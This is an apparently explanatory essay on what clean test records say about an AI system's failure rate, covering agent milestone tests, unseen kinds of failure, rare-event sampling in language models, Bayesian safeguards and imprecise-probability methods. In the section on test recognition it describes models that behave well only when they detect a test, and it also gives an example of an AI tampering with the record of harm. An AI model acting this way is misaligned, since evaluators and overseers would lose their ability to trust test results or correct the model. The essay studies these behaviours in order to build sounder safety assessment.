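- Suppose the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. It then needs only four successes altogether, in any positions. The chance of that is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is 10.

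Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove that letting p differ between milestones doesn't change these two limits. A computer-assisted calculation raises the first limit from 169 to 185. An assessor who used the limit of 169 for an agent that saves its progress would be badly wrong, because with p = 0.088 such an agent would finish the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To limit the chance of finishing to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure erases the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps it.

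The calculation assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. It also assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the tests. The tests don't check this. Suppose 5% of campaigns begin with a leaked password that lets the agent pass every step, and the agent has no chance without one. In separate tests, two steps would each succeed 5% of the time, which suggests a 0.25% chance of passing both. The true chance is 5%, because the same password works for both steps. An agent that learns from its failures would break the assumption too. In 2024, Højmark and colleagues found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

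### Kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet

Developers often find failures in testing and fix them, so their test record is clean only in the sense that known problems no longer occur. They worry about a kind of failure that nobody has seen, which they can't list as a hypothesis because they can't describe it.

Statisticians met this problem when estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If 12 kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 3,000 test sessions, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new kind is 12/3,000, or 0.4%. If no failures occur, the estimate is zero, so a cautious developer also needs an upper bound.

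*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid even if developers check it after every session and stop testing whenever they like. An ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee if the developer keeps checking it and stops at a favourable moment. The method is based on an imaginary gambler who bets in each session that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. The gambler gains a little when nothing new turns up and loses when something does. If the true chance is at least u, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. When it does grow twentyfold, the developer can conclude that the chance is below u.

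If none of the sessions has failed, any failure would be a new kind, so the bound applies to p itself. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.0015, compared with 0.001 from the rule of three. It is higher because it remains valid no matter when the evaluator decides to stop testing.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding-agent sessions. They used a language model to identify failures and grouped them into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. That is a loose bound for a system with thousands of users. It also makes no distinction between trivial and catastrophic new failures, and merging similar kinds of failure would lower it without making the agent safer.

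Checking every session is expensive, so they also tested a version in which a cheap automatic judge labels most sessions and the developer audits a sample. This cut careful checks from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The guarantee holds only if every real failure has some chance of being audited. If the judge always misses one kind of failure and nobody audits the sessions it passes, that kind will never appear in the record.

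### Estimating probabilities that plain sampling returns as zero

If a model produces a given output with probability 10^-7, a million random samples will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. Plain sampling then gives an estimate of zero. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such probabilities by concentrating on samples that come close to the event.

One of these, multilevel splitting, replaces a rare event with a series of more common ones. The researcher scores each sample by how close it comes to the event, keeps the best tenth, makes altered copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If it takes nine rounds to reach the event, its estimated probability is 0.1^9, or 10^-9. With 1,000 samples per round, this takes 9,000 samples, whereas plain sampling would need billions to see the event even a few times.

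In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply this to small language models with one to four layers. The rare event is that the model, given a random input, chooses one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. Four billion random samples had already established the true probabilities, so Parulekar and Liu could check each method on 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

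Making small changes to text is difficult, so the new method alters the numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a token. Earlier methods that search through input text often found nothing for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Another earlier method never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method's estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered. It also depends on a simplified description of how those numbers usually vary, and errors in that description caused some of its worst underestimates.

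To compare these methods, the researchers needed a score that penalises a wrong estimate. Suppose the true probability is q and the estimate is x. A common choice, the Itakura-Saito loss, is

q/x − ln(q/x) − 1.

The loss is 0 if the estimate is right, 1.4 if it is ten times too high, 6.7 if it is ten times too low and infinite if it is 0. One zero among 256 estimates therefore makes a method's average loss infinite, however good the other 255 are, and two methods with one zero each can't be ranked by their averages.

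An infinite penalty makes sense when an estimate of zero means that the event is impossible, which is the mistake Cromwell's rule warns against. Here zero means only that the search found nothing. Earlier researchers avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's outputs to fit the known answers, which nobody could do for a real system whose failure probability is unknown. Parulekar and Liu instead add a tiny constant inside the score. With one of their settings, an estimate of zero for an event of probability 10^-7 receives a severe but finite penalty of about 300,000.

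The score can also penalise underestimates more or less heavily. When it penalised high and low errors about equally, the new method scored better for two of the three models and tied for the third. When it penalised underestimates much more, the older method that overestimates did better. An evaluator worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer that bias, although the earlier newborn screening example showed that a high estimate isn't always the cautious one.

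Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, work with whole responses. Their method starts many responses to one prompt, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely each seems to end in harmful text. It copies responses in the groups that seem more likely to end that way and drops some from the crowded groups. Each response has a weight, and copying or dropping responses doesn't change their group's total weight. The estimate is therefore correct on average, however well or badly the method sorts the responses.

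In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the probability of a toxic continuation was estimated at 1.24 × 10^-5 from a million plain samples. With a budget of 14,336 samples, plain sampling would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. The best version of the weighted method gave zero in 2.9% of runs, and its estimates averaged 1.29 × 10^-5.

This improvement is smaller than it looks because the estimates varied widely between runs. Their standard deviation was 2.0 × 10^-5, larger than the probability being estimated, and plain sampling would have needed only about twice as many samples to do as well. Avoiding zeros also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Another version returned zero in only 5.9% of runs but was less accurate than plain sampling because it occasionally gave estimates that were far too high.

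Liu and colleagues studied a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, using attempts to extract harmful answers that succeeded between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time. Their method's estimates were closer to the reference figures than the competing methods' estimates, but plain sampling can measure rates that high. For rates near 10^-9 in a large current model, there would be no plain-sampling figure to check an estimate against.

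All of these methods need the event defined in advance, so they can't find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Liu and colleagues can change the definition afterwards, though. When they widened "toxic" to include milder stories, the best version of their method estimated the new probability from the same samples with an error of about 1%. Two rival methods, whose samples were targeted at the original definition, underestimated it by about 60%.

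### When the model can recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. But a language model may be able to tell a test from real use, because a test can contain a made-up company, an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave or a task that only a safety researcher would set. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, clean results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

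If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 10% provide evidence about its behaviour in use. So 3,000 clean runs count as about 300, just as they would if the evaluation missed nine in ten failures. More runs help slowly, but they don't help at all if the model recognises every test.

The assessor usually doesn't know which case applies. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is acceptable and fails once in 10,000 uses, a 15% chance that it fails once in 100 uses and just as often in tests, and a 5% chance that it fails once in 100 uses but never in tests.

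| Clean test runs | Fails once in 100, in tests too | Fails once in 100, but never in tests | Chance of failure on the next real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 520 | 0.1% | 6.2% | 0.07% |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% | 7.8% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 14.5% | 0.15% |

The first 520 runs are useful because they almost eliminate the model that fails openly. Further clean runs make the assessor slightly more worried, because a model that never fails in tests is more likely to produce them than one that fails once in 10,000. The only way to improve the estimate is to find evidence about the 5%.

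Kaur makes the same point with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If a model adopts one policy as soon as it infers that it is under test, all its test results depend on that policy. Evaluators can then learn no more about the model's safety from any number of different tests than they could from knowing the policy itself.

Current models can recognise at least some tests. In work on the realism of its sabotage evaluations, UK AISI separates clues in the simulated environment from clues in the task. After the institute improved the environment, models could no longer reliably tell real deployment data from ordinary deployment tasks run inside it. But the clues in the task remained, and when asked, the models could still reliably tell alignment evaluations from harmless deployment data.

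Developers also report signs that models recognize tests. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 that the model says significantly more often than earlier models did that it may be in a test. In its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded significant. A critique of an earlier Anthropic report, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that such figures are underestimates. Evaluators who read a model's written reasoning will miss any reasoning that it doesn't write down.

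These measurements make it hard to justify a prior near zero for the hypothesis in the table's third column, though none of them establishes that a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model that correctly picks out tests when asked may not look for them otherwise, and one that notices a test may do what it would have done anyway. An assessor who wants to rely on thousands of clean runs has to argue separately that recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, or build tests that the model can't recognise.

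### The prior on the true explanation

A clean test result is equally likely whether a model behaves well everywhere or only in tests it recognises. The tests therefore can't change the odds between these two hypotheses, so the assessor's prior has to set them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) face this dependence on the prior in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which proposes a safeguard that checks each action before an AI system takes it.

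The safeguard keeps a list of theories about how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. For a proposed action, each theory gives a chance of harm. Averaging these chances could hide a real danger if the true theory has a low probability, and relying on the most pessimistic theory would forbid almost everything. The researchers therefore look for a theory that is both pessimistic and plausible. One of their results holds with probability at least 1 − δ at every step:

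chance of harm ≤ [largest value of (posterior of a theory × its chance of harm)] / (δ × prior of the true theory).

The true theory's prior is in the denominator, so a small prior makes the bound weak. Suppose the largest value of the numerator is 10^-6 and δ is 0.05.

| Prior of the true theory | Upper bound on the chance of harm |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 |
| One in a million | 20, which is no limit on a probability |
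| 0 | none |

The prior matters because evidence can be misleading. Bad luck can lower a true theory's posterior probability for a while, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior. For example, in Ben's update, 3,000 passes cut the probability of p = 0.001 to about a twentieth of its prior. If p were 0.001, such a run would happen about one time in twenty. A theory with a prior of zero stays at zero even if it is true.

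Bengio and colleagues also prove a tighter bound. The safeguard ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total. It then uses the highest chance of harm under any theory it kept. The true theory is kept with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times its prior. A lower prior for the true theory therefore requires a smaller α, which makes the list longer and leads the safeguard to block more actions.

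They tested this safeguard in a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten options with unknown rewards and dies if a reward is too high. At the start, 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards were equally likely. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often.

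The list in the game always included the true description, but outside the game someone has to write the list, and nobody can check that it includes the truth. Bengio and colleagues count this among the open problems and hope that partial explanations could replace complete theories of the world.

One of their examples resembles the recognised test. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the two theories agree about every observation, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. If an AI system tampers with the recording, the data will start to favour the wrong theory. Until then, a small enough α probably keeps both theories on the list. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the safeguard can block the first attempt at tampering.

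## Compare the methods and make the decision

Assessors who agree that a system has passed 3,000 independent trials can still disagree about the chance that it fails the next one. The table shows this chance under each method, first with no failures in the 3,000 trials and then with one.

| Method | Formula after n passes | No failures in 3,000 | One failure in 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform prior | 1/(n + 2) | 0.00033 | 0.00067 |
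| Jeffreys's prior | 1/(2(n + 1)) | 0.00017 | 0.00050 |
| Haldane's prior | 0 | 0 | 0.00033 |
| Imprecise Beta model, s = 1 | 0 to 1/(n + 1) | 0 to 0.00033 | 0.00033 to 0.00067 |
| Imprecise Beta model, s = 2 | 0 to 2/(n + 2) | 0 to 0.00067 | 0.00033 to 0.00100 |
| Dempster's method | 0 to 1/(n + 1) | 0 to 0.00033 | 0.00033 to 0.00067 |
| CBI, 80% sure that p is at most 0.0001 | found by search | 0 to 0.00013 | 0 to 1 |

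In the first six rows, one failure adds about 0.00033 to every figure. That doubles the estimate from the uniform prior, triples the one from Jeffreys's prior and raises the one from Haldane's prior above zero. After the failure, the largest of these three estimates is only twice the smallest. The lower limits from the imprecise Beta model and Dempster's method also rise above zero.

The failure changes CBI's interval the most, from the narrowest to the widest, because the assessor's 80% probability could all have been on p = 0, which the failure rules out.

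### Turning an interval into a choice

Suppose a hospital uses software with this clean record. A technician checks each result at a cost of £250 and catches any failure. An uncaught failure costs £1 million. The hospital is deciding whether to drop the check, which makes sense if the expected cost of uncaught failures is below £250 per use. Under Dempster's method, that expected cost is between £0 and £333.

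The cautious rule is to act on the upper limit. Salako and Muhammad describe CBI as this kind of decision, in which the assessor accepts the software only if its worst-case chance of future success reaches an agreed minimum. Here the upper limit is £333, so the hospital keeps the check.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected costs, and the weight on the highest is called the pessimism index. With an index of 80%, the weighted cost is £267, so the hospital keeps the check. With an index of 50%, the cost is £167, so the hospital drops the check. The decision changes at an index of 75%.

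Smets proposed converting a belief function to a single probability distribution when it is time to decide. He called the result the pignistic probability. The assessor divides each mass equally among the answers in its set. After n passes, Dempster's method leaves a mass of 1/(n + 1) on "fails" and "does not fail" together, so half of it goes to each. The pignistic probability of failure is

1/(2(n + 1)),

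or 0.00017, exactly the estimate from Jeffreys's prior. The two also agree after r failures, when both equal (r + 1/2)/(n + 1).

| Rule | Expected cost of dropping the check, no failures | Choice | Expected cost after one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper limit | £333 | keep | £666 |
| Hurwicz, 80% on the worse end | £267 | keep | £600 |
| Pignistic probability, or Hurwicz with 50% | £167 | drop | £500 |
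| Lower limit | £0 | drop | £333 |

If one of the 3,000 trials had failed, the hospital would keep the check under all of these rules. The rules would also agree if the check cost £400, because even the upper limit is below that. The width of an interval affects the decision only when the cost of the alternative falls inside the interval.

According to Denœux, Smets had two reasons for his conversion. The first was that betting with ordinary probabilities protects people from accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Smets also thought that converting a mixture of two belief functions should give the same mixture of their converted probabilities, and he showed that only equal division does this.

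But equal division depends on how the assessor lists the answers. If the hospital distinguishes four equally costly kinds of failure, four of its five answers are failures. The pignistic probability of failure then rises to four-fifths of 1/3,001 and the expected cost to £267, so the hospital keeps the check even though the software has not changed.

Denœux gives an example of the same problem under complete ignorance. An investor averages the payoffs of two buildings over good and bad economic conditions and prefers the apartment block. If the investor splits "good conditions" into "good, with life on Mars" and "good, without life on Mars", the office building has the higher average payoff.

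Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed a dominance axiom that rules this out. It applies when we know only the set of possible outcomes for each of two options. Under the axiom, one option is at least as good as the other if its best and worst outcomes are at least as good as the other's. The value of a set then depends only on its best and worst outcomes, as in Hurwicz's rule, so relabelling the failures has no effect. Hurwicz's rule is therefore the better choice here, although someone has to supply the index.

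### The objection that intervals postpone the choice

Bayesians object that the hospital must either keep the check or drop it, and an interval doesn't determine which. Verbert and colleagues quote Dennis Lindley's view that probability is "the only sensible description of uncertainty". Leonard Savage gave this view a mathematical basis by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven axioms must choose as if they were maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. His first axiom requires that a person can rank any two options, even with no evidence about them.

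One rule for intervals, interval dominance, does leave the hospital without an answer. Under this rule, the hospital prefers an option only if that option's worst expected result is at least as good as the other's best. The check costs £250 and dropping it has an expected cost between £0 and £333, so the rule favours neither option. In practice the hospital would still be choosing to keep paying for the check.

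Hurwicz's rule always gives an answer, but a Bayesian can object that choosing its index amounts to choosing a prior. With an index of α, the estimated chance of failure after n tests with no failures is α/(n + 1), the same as the estimate from a Beta(α, 1 − α) prior. The two estimates remain equal after any number of failures. An index of 80% therefore leads to the same decision about the check as a Beta(0.8, 0.2) prior, and the tests don't justify choosing either.

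The equivalence no longer holds when a high failure rate benefits the decision-maker. With an index of 80%, an insurer would want at least £267 to cover a £1 million failure. With the same index, someone buying a ticket that pays £1 million if the software fails would offer at most £67, because a low failure rate is the worse case for the buyer. A person with the Beta(0.8, 0.2) prior would use £267 for both. The gap is an advantage only if it is reasonable to become more cautious when there is little evidence.

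Many people do become more cautious. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win €100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, which suggests that they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability distribution fits both choices, but they do fit a rule of choosing the bet with the greater lower probability. That probability is one-third for red and 0 for black, and two-thirds for "black or yellow" and one-third for "red or yellow". A Bayesian can still say that people choose badly, since the experiment only shows how they choose.

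A more practical reply is that the person who reports the evidence often doesn't make the decision. Verbert and colleagues note that reasoning under uncertainty and deciding under uncertainty have different requirements for how the uncertainty is described. In maintenance, for example, other people use a fault diagnosis to draw up forecasts and schedules. An assessor who reports the range 0 to 0.00033, instead of choosing a single value such as 0.00017, lets each of them apply their own costs and caution.

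The hospital can also use the interval to judge whether more testing could help. Another 1,000 passes would bring the upper limit just below £250, and the cautious hospital could then drop the check. By Dempster's method, the chance of a failure during those 1,000 trials is at most 25%. These figures are a good reason to consider further tests, but not a reason to prefer intervals, because a Bayesian can do a similar calculation from a prior.

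### When poorer data make a collision look less likely

We can also judge methods by how often they lead people to believe something false. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, found a case in which standard probability calculations do badly by this measure.

When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators use tracking data to estimate the distance between the satellites. They describe the error in that estimate with a bell-shaped distribution and calculate the probability that the true distance is less than the satellites' combined radius. If the data are poor, the distribution spreads over a large area and little of it falls within that radius. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking lowers the calculated probability of a collision. Aerospace engineers call this probability dilution.

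The calculated probability is highest when the data put the satellites on a direct collision course. If the standard error is S in each direction and the combined radius is R, this maximum is

1 − e^(−R²/(2S²)).

The next table applies the formula to satellites with a combined radius of five metres. The last column uses the threshold of a NASA team that treats any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk.

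| Standard error of the distance | Highest collision probability the operator can calculate | Chance of flagging a real head-on collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 0.50% | 91% |
| 100 m | 0.12% | 65% |
| 170 m | 0.04% | 0 |
| 500 m | 0.005% | 0 |

With an error of 50 metres, the operator is always at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. With an error of 170 metres or more, no tracking result can produce a warning. Balch and colleagues report that errors of hundreds of metres are usual. A lower threshold would catch more collisions, but the right threshold differs for every encounter because it depends on the quality of the data.

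More variation can sometimes make a collision less likely. If two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushes one in a random direction, a stronger push is more likely to separate them. Poor tracking data, however, only make the operator less certain where the satellites are.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to one. An operator with poor data has little reason to believe either, but a low probability for one forces a high probability for the other.

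A general theorem applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a smooth, bounded density over an unknown quantity. For any level of belief and any frequency, both below 100%, there is some false claim to which the method gives at least that much belief at least that often.

The proof uses a very small interval around the true value. Because the density is bounded, a narrow enough interval gets very little probability. The false claim that the true value lies outside the interval therefore gets nearly all the probability.

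For example, suppose p is exactly 0.0001 and an assessor starts from the uniform prior. After 3,000 trials, however many failed, the assessor will give at least 99.94% probability to the claim that p differs from 0.0001 by more than one ten-millionth. The claim is false, but nobody would base a decision on it.

So the theorem shows only that some posterior probabilities are misleading, not which ones. Martin (2024) calls it only an existence result and partly answers the question in his title, *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, worked through several examples and found the more extreme cases where the claim concerned a non-linear function of several unknowns. The distance between two satellites is a function of this kind.

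### Testing the methods by their error rates

To avoid false confidence, a method must be able to leave some belief uncommitted. That isn't enough, because a belief function that leaves almost nothing uncommitted behaves almost like a probability. Balch and colleagues therefore adopt a criterion from Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. For every α, the chance that the data give a false claim a belief of 1 − α or more must be at most α. For example, a false claim may get a belief of 95% or more at most one time in twenty.

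Under the criterion, belief that p is at most 0.001 can be no higher than 95.0% after a clean record. If p is just above 0.001, that claim is false, but the system still passes all 3,000 trials 5.0% of the time. A clean record must give no belief to the claim that p is above 0.00001, because that claim is false for a perfect system, which always passes.

| Method | Belief that p is at most 0.001 | Belief that p is above 0.00001 |
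| --- | --- | --- |
| Most that the criterion allows | 95.0% | 0 |
| Dempster's method | 95.0% | 0 |
| Imprecise Beta model, s = 1 (lower probability) | 95.0% | 0 |
| Uniform prior | 95.0% | 97% |
| Jeffreys's prior | 98.6% | 81% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) prior | 99.99% | 3% |

A regulator or an operator might care about these claims. With the uniform prior, an assessor who tests a perfect system will always end up 97% sure that it fails more than once in 100,000 uses. Beta(0.01, 1) nearly avoids that error, but if p is just above 0.001, one test in twenty will leave the assessor almost certain that p is at most 0.001. Putting half the prior on perfection and spreading the rest uniformly has the same effect, cutting the 97% to 0.03% and raising the belief that p is at most 0.001 to 99.998%.

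An ordinary 95% confidence region also satisfies the criterion if the analyst gives 95% belief to any claim that is true everywhere in the region, and none to other claims. For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a 99.9% confidence region around each object's estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the distance between the two regions is less than the objects' combined radius. If the tracking errors follow the assumed bell curve, this limits the chance of missing a real collision to 0.227%. Poorer data make the regions larger, so the operator has to manoeuvre more often or collect more data.

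Martin has since developed this approach using possibility theory, in which the plausibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two separate plausibilities instead of their sum. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), Martin, Prim and colleagues argue that this prevents an analyst from building up confidence by combining many claims that the data merely fail to contradict. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) adds that whenever a valid method produces nested regions, some possibility measure is at least as informative. Dempster's ranges for a clean record are nested, so his beliefs already have this possibilistic form.

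### How Bayesians answer

The first Bayesian answer is that the affected claims, such as the one about a ten-millionth, are too artificial to matter. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, replies that many ordinary-looking claims are affected too, and that a claim's size doesn't affect whether it is true. The satellite example and the second column of the table support his reply. But Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check, case by case, whether the affected claims matter in practice.

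A better answer is that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and belong to the model, as *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) concedes. Suppose satellites really do pass each other at distances spread evenly over a wide area. Then 99.5% of the encounters that look like direct hits on data with a 50-metre error will be misses, and the calculated collision probability of 0.5% is correct. An operator who ignored those warnings would be right 199 times out of 200 but wrong about every collision among them. The fault would then lie in the decision to ignore a 0.5% chance of losing a satellite.

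The error-rate criterion has the opposite weakness, because it does not depend on how common bad systems are. In the earlier population of a million systems, the 95% belief from Dempster's method that p was below 0.001 was wrong for about 77% of the systems that passed. The method still met the criterion, because only about one in 400 of the bad systems passed.

Balch and colleagues also acknowledge an old Bayesian complaint that a method can have good error rates and still be absurd. An assessor could ignore the tests, roll a twenty-sided die and announce a 95% belief that p is at most 0.001 if it lands on 20. If the claim is false, the assessor would announce that belief only 5% of the time, which meets the criterion. Good error rates are therefore worth demanding when nobody can justify a prior, but they can't replace knowledge of similar systems.

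### Adding a partial prior

Most assessors know something, but not enough to specify a full prior. CBI turns the 80% belief into 98.4% confidence that p is at most 0.001, but the original criterion allows only 95.0%. Martin's series on partial priors, starting with *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022), measures error rates relative to what the assessor assumed beforehand.

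By that standard the 98.4% is acceptable. If the assessor is right, at most 20% of such systems have a p above 0.001, and at most 5% of those would pass every trial. The assessor would then falsely conclude that p is at most 0.001 at most 1% of the time, which is within the 1.6% that a belief of 98.4% allows. This bound depends on the 80% being right. If half of such systems had a p just above 0.001, the error could occur 2.5% of the time, which is more than the 1.6% allowed.

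*First results* also shows that a method that meets the criterion with no prior information still meets it when a partial prior is available. An assessor can therefore fall back on the 95.0% if a regulator rejects the 80%. The second part of the series, *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022), warns that with a partial prior, a method can satisfy the new criterion and still produce 95% confidence regions that contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

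### What to report

A bare statement that a system passed 3,000 tests leaves a reader unable to reproduce any of these answers. A report on the running example could give the following information:

- The definition of a trial. Each trial was one simulated demand, which the testers drew at random from the expected mix of demands. They reset the program before each one, kept the same version throughout and decided on 3,000 trials in advance.
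- The prior or set of priors, and the reason for it. Before the tests, the assessor was 80% sure that p was at most 0.0001, based on the record of similar programs from the same company. The assessor made no other assumption about p.
- Everything that got a probability of zero. The calculation excludes any dependence between trials and any kind of demand that isn't in the test mix. An assessor who used a smooth prior would also have to say that it excludes perfection.
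- The detection rate. The testers planted 50 failures and the check caught all of them, so they are 95% confident that it catches at least 94%.
- The claim, and the kind of number attached to it. If the check catches 94% of failures, every prior that fits the 80% belief gives at least a 98% probability that p is at most 0.001. The report makes no claim that the system is perfect.
- The result that would overturn the claim. A single confirmed failure would reduce the guaranteed confidence from 98% to zero. The operator has agreed to take the system out of service if that happens.
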